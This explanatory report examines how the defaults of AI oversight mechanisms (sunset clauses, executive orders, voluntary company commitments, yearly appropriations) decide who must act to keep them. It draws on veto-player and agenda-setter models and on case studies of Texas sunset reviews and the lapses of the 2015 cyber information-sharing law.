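# Default Settings and the Burden of Action in AI Oversight: Why Some Safety Mechanisms Last and Others Lapse

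## What does it mean for an oversight mechanism to continue by default?

AI oversight means checking whether AI systems are safe and whether the companies that build them meet their obligations. Governments do part of it through testing centres that examine new models. The American one is CAISSI, a small division of the Commerce Department formerly called the AI Safety Institute and CAISI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Companies do another part under safety policies they write and joint pledges they sign. Laws provide the rest. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, South Korea has a national AI law, and California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

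All of these arrangements can end, but some continue until someone stops them, while others stop unless someone renews them. A mechanism's *default* is what happens to it if nobody makes any further decision about it.

Suppose a legislature sets up two AI testing offices on the same day, under laws that differ only in the last clause. Each office has forty staff, the same budget, the same power to examine models before release and the same duty to publish its findings. One, the sunset office, closes after three years unless the legislature passes a law to renew it. The other, the standing office, runs until the legislature passes a law to abolish it.

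The two offices look the same for three years. Suppose the legislature then spends the decisive months on an election and a budget dispute. Most members mildly favor AI testing, but no bill about it reaches a vote, so the sunset office closes and the standing office stays open. If most members instead thought AI testing was a waste of money, and still no bill reached a vote, the outcome would be the same. Neither default is safer in general, because inaction can close the sunset office when most members want testing and keep the standing office open when most do not.

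The sunset clause determines who bears the *burden of action*, the need to act that falls on whoever wants an outcome other than the default. Supporters of the sunset office must find a sponsor, a place on the calendar and a majority before a fixed date, while its opponents can simply wait. With the standing office, the opponents need the sponsor and the majority. If legislating took no effort and majorities always got their way, the clause would not affect whether an office survived.

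A mechanism *lapses* when it ends or stops working because nobody took an action it needed. It is *repealed*, or *revoked* if it is an order, when someone acts to end it. Unlike a repeal, which leaves a record of who voted for it, a lapse may leave only a date, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone intended it. If a committee chair quietly keeps a renewal bill off the agenda, the record looks the same as if the committee had forgotten the bill.

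The sunset office closes because of a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a law, power or body on a set date unless someone renews it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes statutes with such clauses as a significant portion of the business before the US Congress, with a long history there and in other countries.

### Three questions to ask of any mechanism

Most real mechanisms have less obvious defaults than the two offices. We can identify a mechanism's default by asking who must act to keep it, how many must agree, and what happens if nobody acts.

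The relevant count is how many people or bodies must agree to change the default outcome. For a law with a sunset clause, that change is renewal, and for a permanent law it is repeal. Each person or body whose consent is needed is a *veto point*. A bill in the US Congress must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate and then get the president's signature, or win a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote there.

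| Mechanism | Who must act to keep it? | How many must agree to change the default outcome? | What happens if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with a sunset clause | Congress and the president, before the date | To renew it: House, Senate and president | It ends on the date |
| Executive order | Nobody | To revoke it: one president | It stays in force, also under later presidents |
| Company's voluntary commitment | The company, by doing what it promised | To drop it: the company's own leadership | The text stays up, and the promised work does not happen |
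| Permanent statute | Nobody | To repeal it: House, Senate and president | It stays in force |

Veto points favour whichever outcome happens by default. A Senate minority that can block a bill can keep a permanent statute in force by blocking its repeal, or let a sunset law expire by blocking its renewal.

An *executive order* is a written directive through which a US president sets policy, mostly by instructing executive branch agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service introduction, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. An order has the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. It remains in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone modifies or revokes it. The burden of action therefore falls on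 a later president who wants to end the order. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) quotes Ed Gillespie, a counselor to President George W. Bush, describing a new order in 2008 as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with".

For a president who dislikes an order, though, the burden is light, because he can issue a new one without delay and without consulting the other branches. Richards gives the example of a rule on notices about union membership. George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post the notices in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. This example illustrates both halves of the table's second row. Clinton's revocation stood for eight years without anyone renewing it, but George W. Bush was able to reverse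 it on his own within weeks of taking office.

Congress can also end most orders, but only by passing a law, which a president who likes the order can veto. Richards cites one study in which Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. Congress can also make an order harder to undo by writing its terms into statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia. A president who wants to end those sanctions must then follow the procedure in the statute.

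A *voluntary commitment* is a safety promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing one called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its scope and enforcement were still unclear. In early November the administration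 had still not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

In the table, the burden of action for such a promise falls on the company, because somebody there has to hire the auditor and convene the committee. If nobody does, the accord stays on the president's social media page but no audit takes place. By contrast, a company can keep a promise to refrain from something, such as releasing a certain kind of model, by doing nothing, so the default favours the promise as long as the company has no strong reason to break it.

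### The renewals inside a permanent body

The standing office continues to exist without a new decision, but it still needs money to pay its forty staff. US law treats a programme's existence and its funding separately. An *authorization* is a law that sets up or continues a programme and defines what it may do. An *appropriation* is a law that lets an agency spend money on it. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorization may be permanent or carry a sunset clause, while Congress normally passes appropriations every year. A permanent American testing office would therefore have two defaults. If Congress did nothing, its founding law would stay in force but its budget would fall to zero.

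Whether a mechanism continues by default is a design choice. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, well over half of federal spending goes to programmes whose authorizing law itself provides the money, including most of the large entitlement programmes. Congress could fund a testing office in the same way, so that it would not need a yearly vote. Congress has also, at times, moved towards yearly renewal. Saturno cites testimony from 1965 in which the director of the Bureau of the Budget estimated that 95% of programmes had long-term or indefinite authorization at the end of the Second World War. Twenty years later, nearly a third of the budget depended on authorizing laws that Congress had to renew each year.

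When the yearly appropriations are late, Congress usually passes a stopgap funding bill, or *continuing resolution*, which funds agencies for a limited time, typically at a rate based on the previous year's. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) counts 207 of them from fiscal year 1977 to fiscal year 2025, with at least one in all but three of those 49 years. Some do little more than change a date. One in December 2015 extended an earlier stopgap by six days, and even that had to go through both chambers and the president. If no bill passes in time, a *funding gap* opens and agencies may have to begin a *shutdown* of the programmes it affects. Federal agencies faced this risk at the start of December 2026. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that their stopgap would run out on December 11 and that failure to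 replace it would cause the third funding lapse of the year.

Most stopgap bills also bar agencies from starting activities that they did not fund the year before. A testing office could continue last year's tests under such a bill, but it would generally have to wait for a full appropriation before starting a programme for a new kind of AI system. Because AI models change within months, the office can fall behind even if its funding stays the same.

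An oversight body also needs enough members to keep working. Many American oversight bodies are commissions whose members decide together, and a commission can act only with a *quorum*, the minimum number of members it needs to do business. Where no special rule applies, the common law sets this at a simple majority. Members' terms end, members resign, presidents remove them, and the Senate can take a long time to confirm successors. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) describes the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The board lacked a quorum for five years between 2017 and 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm nominees, even though its founding statute was in force the whole time. The statute makes a lapse somewhat less likely by letting members stay for up to a year after their terms end, but the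 vacancies lasted much longer than that.

The answers to the three questions can differ for different parts of one body. The standing office's founding law stays in force without anyone acting. But Congress and the president must approve its funding every year, someone must appoint a new director whenever one leaves, and someone inside the office must publish its reports.

### Formal and working survival

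A mechanism has *formal survival* if it still exists in law or on paper. It has *working survival* if it still does its job, with staff, money, members and published output. The law treats the two separately. Saturno explains that when Congress doesn't provide enough money for an agency, the agency's statutory duties remain, even though it may be unable to carry them out. The government's guide to appropriations law cites an 1886 Supreme Court decision for the principle that a shortage of funds does not repeal a law by implication.

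Congress can deliberately leave an order in force but deny it money. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order that provided for a Legal Examining Unit in the civil service. Richards lists a dozen appropriations laws from 1997 to 2009 in which Congress forbade the use of any funds to set up that unit. Such a ban has much the same practical result as revoking the order, but it has to be repeated in each yearly spending law, so the unit's opponents had to keep renewing it.

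A programme can also continue after its authorization of funding expires, if Congress appropriates money for it anyway. Such an appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization", in the words of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which Saturno quotes. The programme may go on for as long as the money does, unless Congress has shown that it meant to end it. Whether the imaginary sunset office closes would therefore depend on how its sunset clause is drafted. A clause that abolishes the office on a set date shows plainly that Congress meant it to close. If the clause only ends the authorization of funding, the office could continue for years after that date, as long as Congress kept funding it.

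An oversight body's formal survival is mostly a yes-or-no question that a lawyer can answer by reading the statutes. Its working survival is a matter of degree, judged by evidence such as the date of its last report, the number of filled posts and the minutes of its last meeting with a quorum. CAISSI is intact on paper, but in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Estimates of how long oversight bodies last will depend on whether researchers count a body in that condition as surviving.

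## Why does it matter who has to act?

Political scientists call the outcome that follows a failed vote the *reversion point*. For the imaginary sunset office, it is a budget of zero, and for the standing office, it is its existing budget and powers. The reversion point is the default that people face when bargaining over a bill, and it affects how much money the office gets as well as whether it survives.

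Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed how the default affects public budgets. In their model, one person or committee, the *agenda setter*, makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Voters compare it with the reversion point, the budget already set by law that applies if the offer fails. The offer passes if at least half of them find it no worse. The setter wants the largest budget that can pass, as a school superintendent or agency head might.

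Suppose a legislature is setting the yearly budget of an AI testing office, somewhere between $0 and $100 million. Each legislator has a preferred budget and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. The median legislator, with as many colleagues wanting less as wanting more, prefers $40 million. If the reversion point (the budget that applies when no proposal passes) is $0, she will accept anything up to $80 million, because $80 million is no further from her preferred budget than $0 is. If the head of the office controls the proposal, he can get the full $80 million. If the reversion point is $30 million, she will accept no more than $50 million. If it is $40 million or more, she has no reason to accept any increase, and the budget stays where it is.

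So the worse the fallback, the more the setter can get. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a 1976 sunset bill, which would have required Congress to reauthorize programmes and review them from a base of zero at least every five years. They suggested that the bill could strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline. If most members were unwilling to let a programme's budget fall to zero, an agency that controlled the proposal could use that threat to get more money.

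Whoever controls the proposal has the advantage, and that may be an opponent of testing. A committee chair who wants no AI testing can let the sunset office expire by not offering a bill. The same chair can do nothing against a standing office with a $40 million budget, because that is the budget the median legislator likes best. If the standing budget were $60 million, the chair could propose cutting it to $20 million, and the median legislator would accept.

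Oregon's school budgets provide some evidence for the model. Before 1987, when a district's voters rejected an operating levy, its spending often fell back to zero or a very low level. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this made it much harder for setters to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The model fits a school referendum better than it fits Congress, where members can offer rival proposals and trade votes.

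### Pivotal votes and veto players

Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, added the Senate's 60-vote hurdle and the president's veto to a model similar to Romer and Rosenthal's. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, describes the order of moves. The median legislator proposes a bill or leaves the policy alone. Senators who dislike the bill can then *filibuster* it, that is, refuse to end debate. If they don't block it, the president decides whether to sign it, and Congress decides whether to override a veto.

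*Revolving Gridlock*, a book that builds on Krehbiel's theory, identifies which senators matter by ranking all 100 from most liberal to most conservative. Senator 41 and the 40 to her left can block any move to the right, and senator 60 and the 40 to his right can block any move to the left. A conservative president's veto extends the blocked range from senator 60 to senator 67, because she and the 33 senators to her right can sustain it. If the president is more moderate than senator 67, the range ends at the president's position. A policy anywhere in this range, the *gridlock interval*, stays where it is even if a majority wants to move it.

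The book's example is the minimum wage. A 1977 law raised it in steps from $2.30 to $3.35 an hour. President Carter later asked Congress to postpone the step due in January 1980, but too few members of his party would act, and the increase took effect on schedule. Under President Reagan, liberal senators had the votes to filibuster a cut and the president was certain to veto an increase, so the wage stayed at $3.35. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against raising it, seven fewer than they needed.

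Carter's failure fits Krehbiel's conclusion that gridlock also occurs when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. Krehbiel argues that the pivotal vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto. This would also explain why bills that pass usually have support from both parties.

A sunset clause changes the default budget to zero but doesn't change the gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that Congress cannot muster the votes to change. Suppose we rank senators by the testing budget they favour, from lowest to highest, and the median senator favours $40 million. If senator 41 favours $15 million, she will accept up to $30 million rather than lose the office, so a renewal bill within that limit can pass. If 41 senators want no office at all, they can filibuster every renewal bill, and the office closes. A standing office with a budget of $40 million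 survives in both cases, because its opponents cannot find 60 votes to abolish it. The default decides whether the office exists only when "office" and "no office" both lie inside the interval. If nearly everyone wants an office, or nearly everyone wants it gone, they get their way under either rule.

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, offers a theory for any political system, from the US Congress to the European Union. A *veto player* is whoever holds a veto point. The theory considers what these players want as well as how many there are. The *winset* of the existing policy is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to it, and if the winset is small, no large change is possible. Tsebelis notes that "default outcome" would be more accurate here than "status quo", but uses the latter because the two are usually the same. They differ under a sunset clause, where an office that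 is currently operating will close by default unless it is renewed.

Counting veto players can mislead, because adding another makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the others. Tsebelis calls this the *absorption rule*. Suppose three bodies that favour testing budgets of $20 million, $40 million and $60 million must all agree to any change in the budget. The middle body will accept any change that the other two both accept, so its veto adds no obstacle.

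Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives a French example. The president's signature on a government ordinance is a formality when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to introduce the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. In the United States, an election can make a law easier or harder to repeal or renew without any change to the Constitution, because it can change how far apart the House, the Senate and the president are politically.

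The theory predicts stability more firmly than it predicts change. Many veto players with widely differing views will keep policy stable. A single veto player can change policy but may not want to, so an executive order that a president can revoke alone may still last.

### Spending that continues and spending that needs a yearly vote

These models treat each decision separately. But when a programme continues by default, this year's agreement also becomes next year's reversion point. T. Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan modelled the consequences in 2014. In their model, two parties divide a fixed budget each year between a public good, which benefits both, and payments to their own supporters. One party proposes and the other accepts or refuses. Spending on the public good is either *discretionary*, falling to zero without a new agreement, or *mandatory*, continuing at last year's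 amount until the parties agree to change it.

With discretionary spending, the party out of power gets little if no budget is agreed, so the proposer can keep more of the money for its own supporters. With mandatory spending, the other party can insist on last year's amount, so the proposer must offer something in return for a change. Andrews (2014) reports Bowen's explanation that the cheapest thing to offer is usually more of the public good, which both sides value. In the model, mandatory programmes lead to more spending on the public good. Both parties also expect to do better with mandatory programmes if they are patient, power changes hands often enough and their preferences are not too far apart.

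The result depends on what the money is spent on. Azzimonti, Mihalache and Karpuska (2020), in *Bargaining over Mandatory Spending and Entitlements*, analysed a similar model in which people dislike large swings in their income. Mandatory spending on a public good still left both parties better off than yearly votes, although it led to too much of the good. Mandatory payments to each party's supporters could be worse than yearly votes if the same party tended to stay in power, because each side used its turn to lock in payments to its own supporters. An office that tests AI models and publishes the results is closer to the public good, while a subsidy for particular AI companies would be closer to the payments.

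The 2014 model also assumes that the parties' preferences stay the same. Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, let them change over time, as views on AI testing surely will. In their model, if all spending needed a yearly vote, its level depended on who was in power. If all of it continued by default, its level either still depended on who was in power or stuck at an outdated amount. More flexible arrangements did better, including programmes with well-chosen expiry dates.

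Parties may also bargain harder when they know that an agreement will last. Dziuda and Loeper show in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* that when each agreement becomes the next default, people with very similar preferences can behave as if they disagreed sharply. A party willing to pay $40 million for AI testing this year might refuse if that amount became the default in every later negotiation. The same concern may make a standing office harder to create, since it would be hard to abolish.

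### How the odds change as consents multiply

A calculation shows how the number of veto points interacts with the default. Suppose any change to an AI testing office's legal position needs the consent of a committee chair, the House, the Senate and the president. Whenever the question comes up, each of the four favours keeping the office with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

If the office needs renewal, all four must favour it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.66. The probability of three renewals in a row is 0.28. If instead the office continues unless all four agree to repeal it, the probability of repeal is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001, each time.

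| Independent consents needed | Survives one renewal date | Survives one repeal attempt | Survives three renewal dates | Survives three repeal attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.999 | 0.39 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.9999 | 0.28 | 0.9997 |

The office survives with probability 0.9 under either rule if there is one decider, or if the four always agree and so act as one. The default matters more with each additional decider who must independently consent.

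Requiring all four to agree on a repeal also protects unpopular offices. If each of the four independently opposed the office with probability 0.9, a standing office would still survive a repeal attempt about a third of the time, while a renewal would almost never succeed.

The assumption of independence matters most. Suppose that half the time a common cause, such as a landslide election or a scandal, makes all four veto points take the same side, and that otherwise they decide independently. Renewal then succeeds with probability 0.78, a modest improvement, but the probability of repeal rises about 500-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.05. The safety of a permanent statute therefore depends largely on how often its opponents win every veto point at once.

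The calculation also assumes only one vote at each date. In practice, supporters who lose a vote can try again before the deadline. With three independent attempts at a renewal, they would have a 0.96 probability of succeeding at least once. Opponents of a standing office can also try repeatedly, but ten attempts, each with a 0.0001 probability of success, would give them only about a 0.001 probability of abolishing it.

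Another assumption is that people treat a renewal and a repeal as the same question. Some legislators who would never vote to abolish a safety office might be content to let it lapse without a recorded vote. That would widen the gap between the two rules.

Bargaining usually makes the gap smaller. In the calculation, each veto point can only say yes or no, but supporters can win over an opponent by accepting a smaller budget or narrower powers. They can also trade one issue for another. During the 1988 filibuster over the minimum wage, Republican leaders planned to hold up the wage bill until the Senate had dealt with 25 of Reagan's judicial nominees. Tsebelis leaves such trades out of his theory because allowing them could make almost any outcome acceptable to everyone.

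Congressional leaders can also put a renewal into a bill that members feel they must pass, such as the yearly spending law. The people at each veto point must then accept or reject the whole bill. If each accepts it with probability 0.99, the renewal succeeds with probability 0.96, even if some of them dislike the office. A clause abolishing a standing office would have the same 0.96 chance in the same bill. Bundling therefore makes the default matter less, whether the office lapses or continues without action, and gives more power to whoever writes the bill, as with Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter. Only records of how long real bodies have lasted can show how much of the gap remains in practice.

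### Habit and inattention

Defaults can matter even when one person decides alone. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some participants saw a neutral list of options, while others learned that most of the money was already in one of them. Participants tended to choose an option more often when it was the existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in Harvard employees' choices of health plan, where newer employees were more likely than long-serving ones to pick recently introduced plans.

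This *status quo bias* affects how individuals choose. The effect of multiple veto points does not depend on it, because four officials who weigh every question afresh would still produce the numbers in the table. The two effects can even oppose each other. In the experiments, doing nothing kept the existing arrangement. But when an office with forty staff at work reaches its expiry date, doing nothing closes it, so an official who prefers what is familiar would want to renew it.

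Limited attention has a different effect. Suppose one official decides alone and favours the office with probability 0.9, but gets to the question only half the time. If the office needs renewal, it survives with probability 0.45, because she must consider the question and say yes. If the office continues by default, it survives with probability 0.95, because she closes it only if she considers the question and says no. The gap of 0.5 is the probability that she never gets to the question, and it would be the same however likely she was to favour the office.

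This matters for executive orders and company commitments, where few people need to agree but they have many other things to do. But an expiry date may itself draw attention. If the date guaranteed that the official considered the renewal, the probability of renewal would go back up to 0.9.

### When the rule stays the same and the world changes

A mechanism that continues unchanged can still lose its effect. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, calls this *policy drift*, in which a policy's rules stay the same but its results change because circumstances change. Most of the American social programmes Hacker studied had resisted attempts to cut them, but they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, such as the loss of private health coverage. Opponents who could not repeal a programme could still weaken it by blocking the updates it needed.

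The minimum wage drifted this way in the 1980s. It stayed at $3.35 while prices rose, and by 1988 Democrats in Congress were arguing that it would take $4.50 to restore its purchasing power. By that estimate the wage had lost about a quarter of its value, so conservatives who wanted a lower minimum wage got one in real terms without passing a bill.

The standing office could drift too. Suppose its forty staff can examine ten AI models a year, and the number of new models rises from ten a year to fifty. The office would then test a fifth of new models instead of all of them, although its statute and budget have not changed. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, describe the same problem at regulatory agencies where the number of inspectors fails to keep up with the activity they regulate.

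Drift can also extend a policy's reach, as Galvin and Hacker found with federal disability insurance. If a law covered only AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, drift could cause it to miss dangerous models as developers learned to build them with less, or to cover ordinary ones as computing became cheap enough for everyone to pass the threshold.

Updating a statute requires the same consents as renewing one. If the standing office needed a new law every three years to keep up with AI, each update would have the same 0.66 chance of passing as a renewal in the earlier calculation. A failed update is less serious than a failed renewal, since the office stays open and its supporters can try again the next year. But its outdated rules are hard to correct, because updates face the same veto points that protect the office from repeal.

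Drift can be deliberate or the result of neglect. Galvin and Hacker conclude that drift is most likely where politics is polarized, there are many veto points, and a policy has only weak provisions for updating itself. Legislatures can reduce it by writing automatic adjustments into the law, such as tying a benefit to inflation. Bowen and colleagues point to American unemployment insurance, which can pay benefits for longer when unemployment is high. A law could likewise tie a testing office's budget to the number of new AI models. The budget would then grow by default, and those who wanted to hold it down would have to act.

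## What happens when a safety law has an expiry date?

An expiry date is another possible defence against drift, because a legislature that must renew a law every ten years has a regular chance to update it. American legislatures have written sunset clauses in this hope since the 1970s. Some agencies have emerged from the process with better rules, but one national security programme ended within days of the House of Representatives voting 409 to 1 to keep it.

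A sunset clause can end a whole law, one power within a law, or an agency. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that warn each other and the government about cyberattacks, had a ten-year term. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 is permanent, but its Section 702, which gave intelligence agencies the power to collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, expired in June 2026. Before a sunset clause closes an agency, there is usually a formal review of whether the government still needs the agency.

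Agency reviews began in Colorado in 1976. After a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause, the state passed a law that would close its regulatory boards on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. About three dozen states passed some version of this law within five years. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few agencies, and roughly a dozen of those states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990. Congress never passed the federal bill of 1976 that Romer and Rosenthal analysed. Instead, it has put expiry dates on particular laws, usually without a review body to prepare the renewal.

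### What Texas did with its agencies

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and still uses it. Each agency under the law has a sunset date, and a renewal typically lasts 12 years. Before its sunset date, the agency writes a self-evaluation. The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, a body of ten legislators and two members of the public, then spend three to eight months examining the agency. The commission holds a public hearing and votes on what to recommend. If it recommends continuing the agency, it must also give the legislature a draft bill to do so.

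From 1977 to 2025, the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reviewed 603 agencies and programmes, of which the legislature abolished 42 and consolidated another 54 (*Sunset in Texas*, 2025). An earlier edition, *Sunset in Texas* (2012), also includes figures for the agencies that survived. The commission had completed 451 reviews by 2011. In 34 of them the agency did not face abolition, for example because the state constitution had created it. In the other 417, the legislature continued the agency in 339 cases (81%), abolished it in 37 (9%), and abolished it but moved some of its functions elsewhere in 41 (10%).

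Closures were much more common at the start. In 1979, the first session with reviews, the legislature continued only 13 of 26 agencies. Half of the 37 outright abolitions came in the first four of 17 sessions. If the two editions count in the same way, the legislature abolished only five agencies outright in the 152 reviews after 2011. The early reviews probably removed the agencies that nobody needed, leaving those with stronger reasons to exist.

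A renewal in Texas needs the House, the Senate and the governor, who don't decide independently and can decide more than once. If they each decided once and independently, each would have to favour renewal about 93% of the time to produce a survival rate of 81%. In 2009 the bills to renew six agencies failed, including those for the departments of transportation and insurance, but the legislature continued all six for two years anyway. In 2011 it did the same for the Public Utility Commission and for the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas. The governor also vetoed the renewal bills of two more agencies that year, which had never happened before, and later legislation kept those two going. So ten of the 39 agencies that Texas counted as "continued" in those two sessions had lost their own renewal bills.

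These rescues suggest that legislators did not treat closing a large agency as a real option. They still had to pass a law to prevent it, but almost all of them could see what would happen if they didn't. A small advisory committee had less protection. The committee that advised on a fund for horse research was one of the six agencies rescued in 2009, and the legislature abolished it two years later.

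The reviews have changed many more agencies than they have closed. The commission reports that 80% of the changes in law it has recommended since 2001 have passed. When it reviewed the state's alcohol regulator in 2018 and 2019, it found rules that had hardly changed since 1935, shortly after Prohibition. The legislature then cut licence and permit types from 75 to 36. Policy drift makes such updates necessary, but a permanent law sets no deadline for them.

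Texas also lets a closing agency keep its full authority for a year while it winds down. The federal law on sharing cyber threats had no wind-down year and no commission assigned to draft its renewal.

### The information-sharing law

Suppose a bank discovers that criminals are attacking its network from a certain internet address. Other banks and the government would benefit from knowing the address, but the bank's lawyers may worry about sharing it. Competitors who exchange information can face antitrust claims, customers can sue over their data, and records held by the government can become public. The 2015 act therefore protected companies from liability, including antitrust liability, for sharing threat information, and exempted that information from federal and state disclosure laws. In return, companies must first remove personal information not directly related to the threat, as the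 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained.

Sharing under the act is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes a federal system that passes threat indicators between computers automatically, so participants can use them immediately. Most of the indicators come from government agencies.

The act expired on September 30, 2025, the day before a government shutdown began. Congress later restored it, let it lapse again, and restored it a second time. The gaps ran from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to official guidance cited in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

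| Date | What happened to the law | Bill that set the new date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Congress passed it with a ten-year term | The act itself |
| September 30, 2025 | It expired | None |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 | The law that reopened the government |
| January 30, 2026 | It expired again | None |
| February 3, 2026 | Congress revived it until September 30, 2026 | The yearly spending law |
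| September 2026 | Congress extended it to December 11, 2026 | A stopgap funding bill |

The law lapsed even though it had supporters in Congress and the administration. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill to renew it through 2035, with some changes. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, sponsored two bipartisan bills to renew it for the same period. The administration's senior cyber officials also wanted a straightforward extension, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

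Rand Paul, the chairman of that Senate committee, opposed a long-term renewal. The chairman decides which bills the committee votes on, and Paul cancelled a session at which Peters expected it to consider the law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports Peters's complaint that Paul has kept every longer renewal from coming up. Senate leaders can bring a bill to the floor without the committee, but if one senator refuses to waive the usual steps, the debate can take days that they want for other business.

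Paul objects mainly to the conduct of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, rather than to the law itself. The agency tried to influence the moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Paul wants an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post, and says he would support a long-term renewal if the amendment passed. The agency and the 2015 act share the abbreviation CISA, and Peters has accused Paul of conflating the two.

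This resembles the bargaining that Romer and Rosenthal described. Most of the people involved disliked the fallback, a lapse, more than Paul did, which gave him a reason to ask for something in exchange for a renewal. A permanent law would have given him no such opening. The threat has held up a ten-year renewal but has not won the amendment, because congressional leaders bypassed the committee by putting short extensions into must-pass funding bills.

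Extending the act through funding bills ties its expiry date to the budget, so a dispute over health care or defence spending can end the legal protections for a company that reports an attack. Those protections don't need annual funding, so a permanent version of the act would have stayed in force during the shutdown. Both lapses ended only when a funding bill passed.

Short extensions also leave no time to rewrite the law, although the chance to do so was supposed to be one benefit of an expiry date. The act does not specifically mention AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he argued that Congress should add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another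 model on its answers. He proposed a medium-length renewal to give Congress time to do this. Peters's first bill would end the uncertainty by extending the act until 2035, but it would leave the 2015 text unchanged, so the old definitions would stay in place by default.

### What companies did in the gap

Some predictions before the first lapse were dire, but its effects were less visible. Companies could still legally share warnings, but the act's protections did not cover new sharing. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* advised clients who wanted to keep sharing to write down their reasons, involve their lawyers and revisit their agreements with sharing partners. The government kept its automated system online, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) had reported it would.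 The Department of Homeland Security had begun building that system under other legal powers before the 2015 act, so the system did not depend on the act as the protections did.

Sharing continued during the first gap, although companies had to reassess its risks, according to Data Protection Report (2025). A year after the original expiry, Daniel said he had not seen "too much change". He thought the law's uncertain status may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more. He attributed other changes, such as fewer alerts from the federal cybersecurity agency, to staff and funding cuts.

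This is weak evidence that the law makes little difference. Daniel's members had already committed to sharing, so they were the companies least likely to stop. Many companies may also have expected Congress to restore the law soon, and a six-week gap is too short to show what they would do if they stopped expecting that. Nobody outside a company sees the warnings that its lawyers decide not to send. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the act the government might again not know the extent of current cyber threats, but neither gap lasted long enough to test that.

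Congress can write a renewal to cover the gap as well. One of Peters's bills would have done this for the autumn of 2025. But a company deciding in October whether to pass on a warning could not rely on a law that Congress might pass in November. Retroactive protection helps companies that shared warnings despite the risk, but it comes too late to persuade more cautious companies to share theirs.

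### The third deadline

In early December 2026 the law was days away from a third lapse. A stopgap funding bill had moved its expiry date from September 30 to December 11, and had also extended a federal fund for replacing old computer systems and a programme that protects government networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). All three extensions would end the night government funding ran out.

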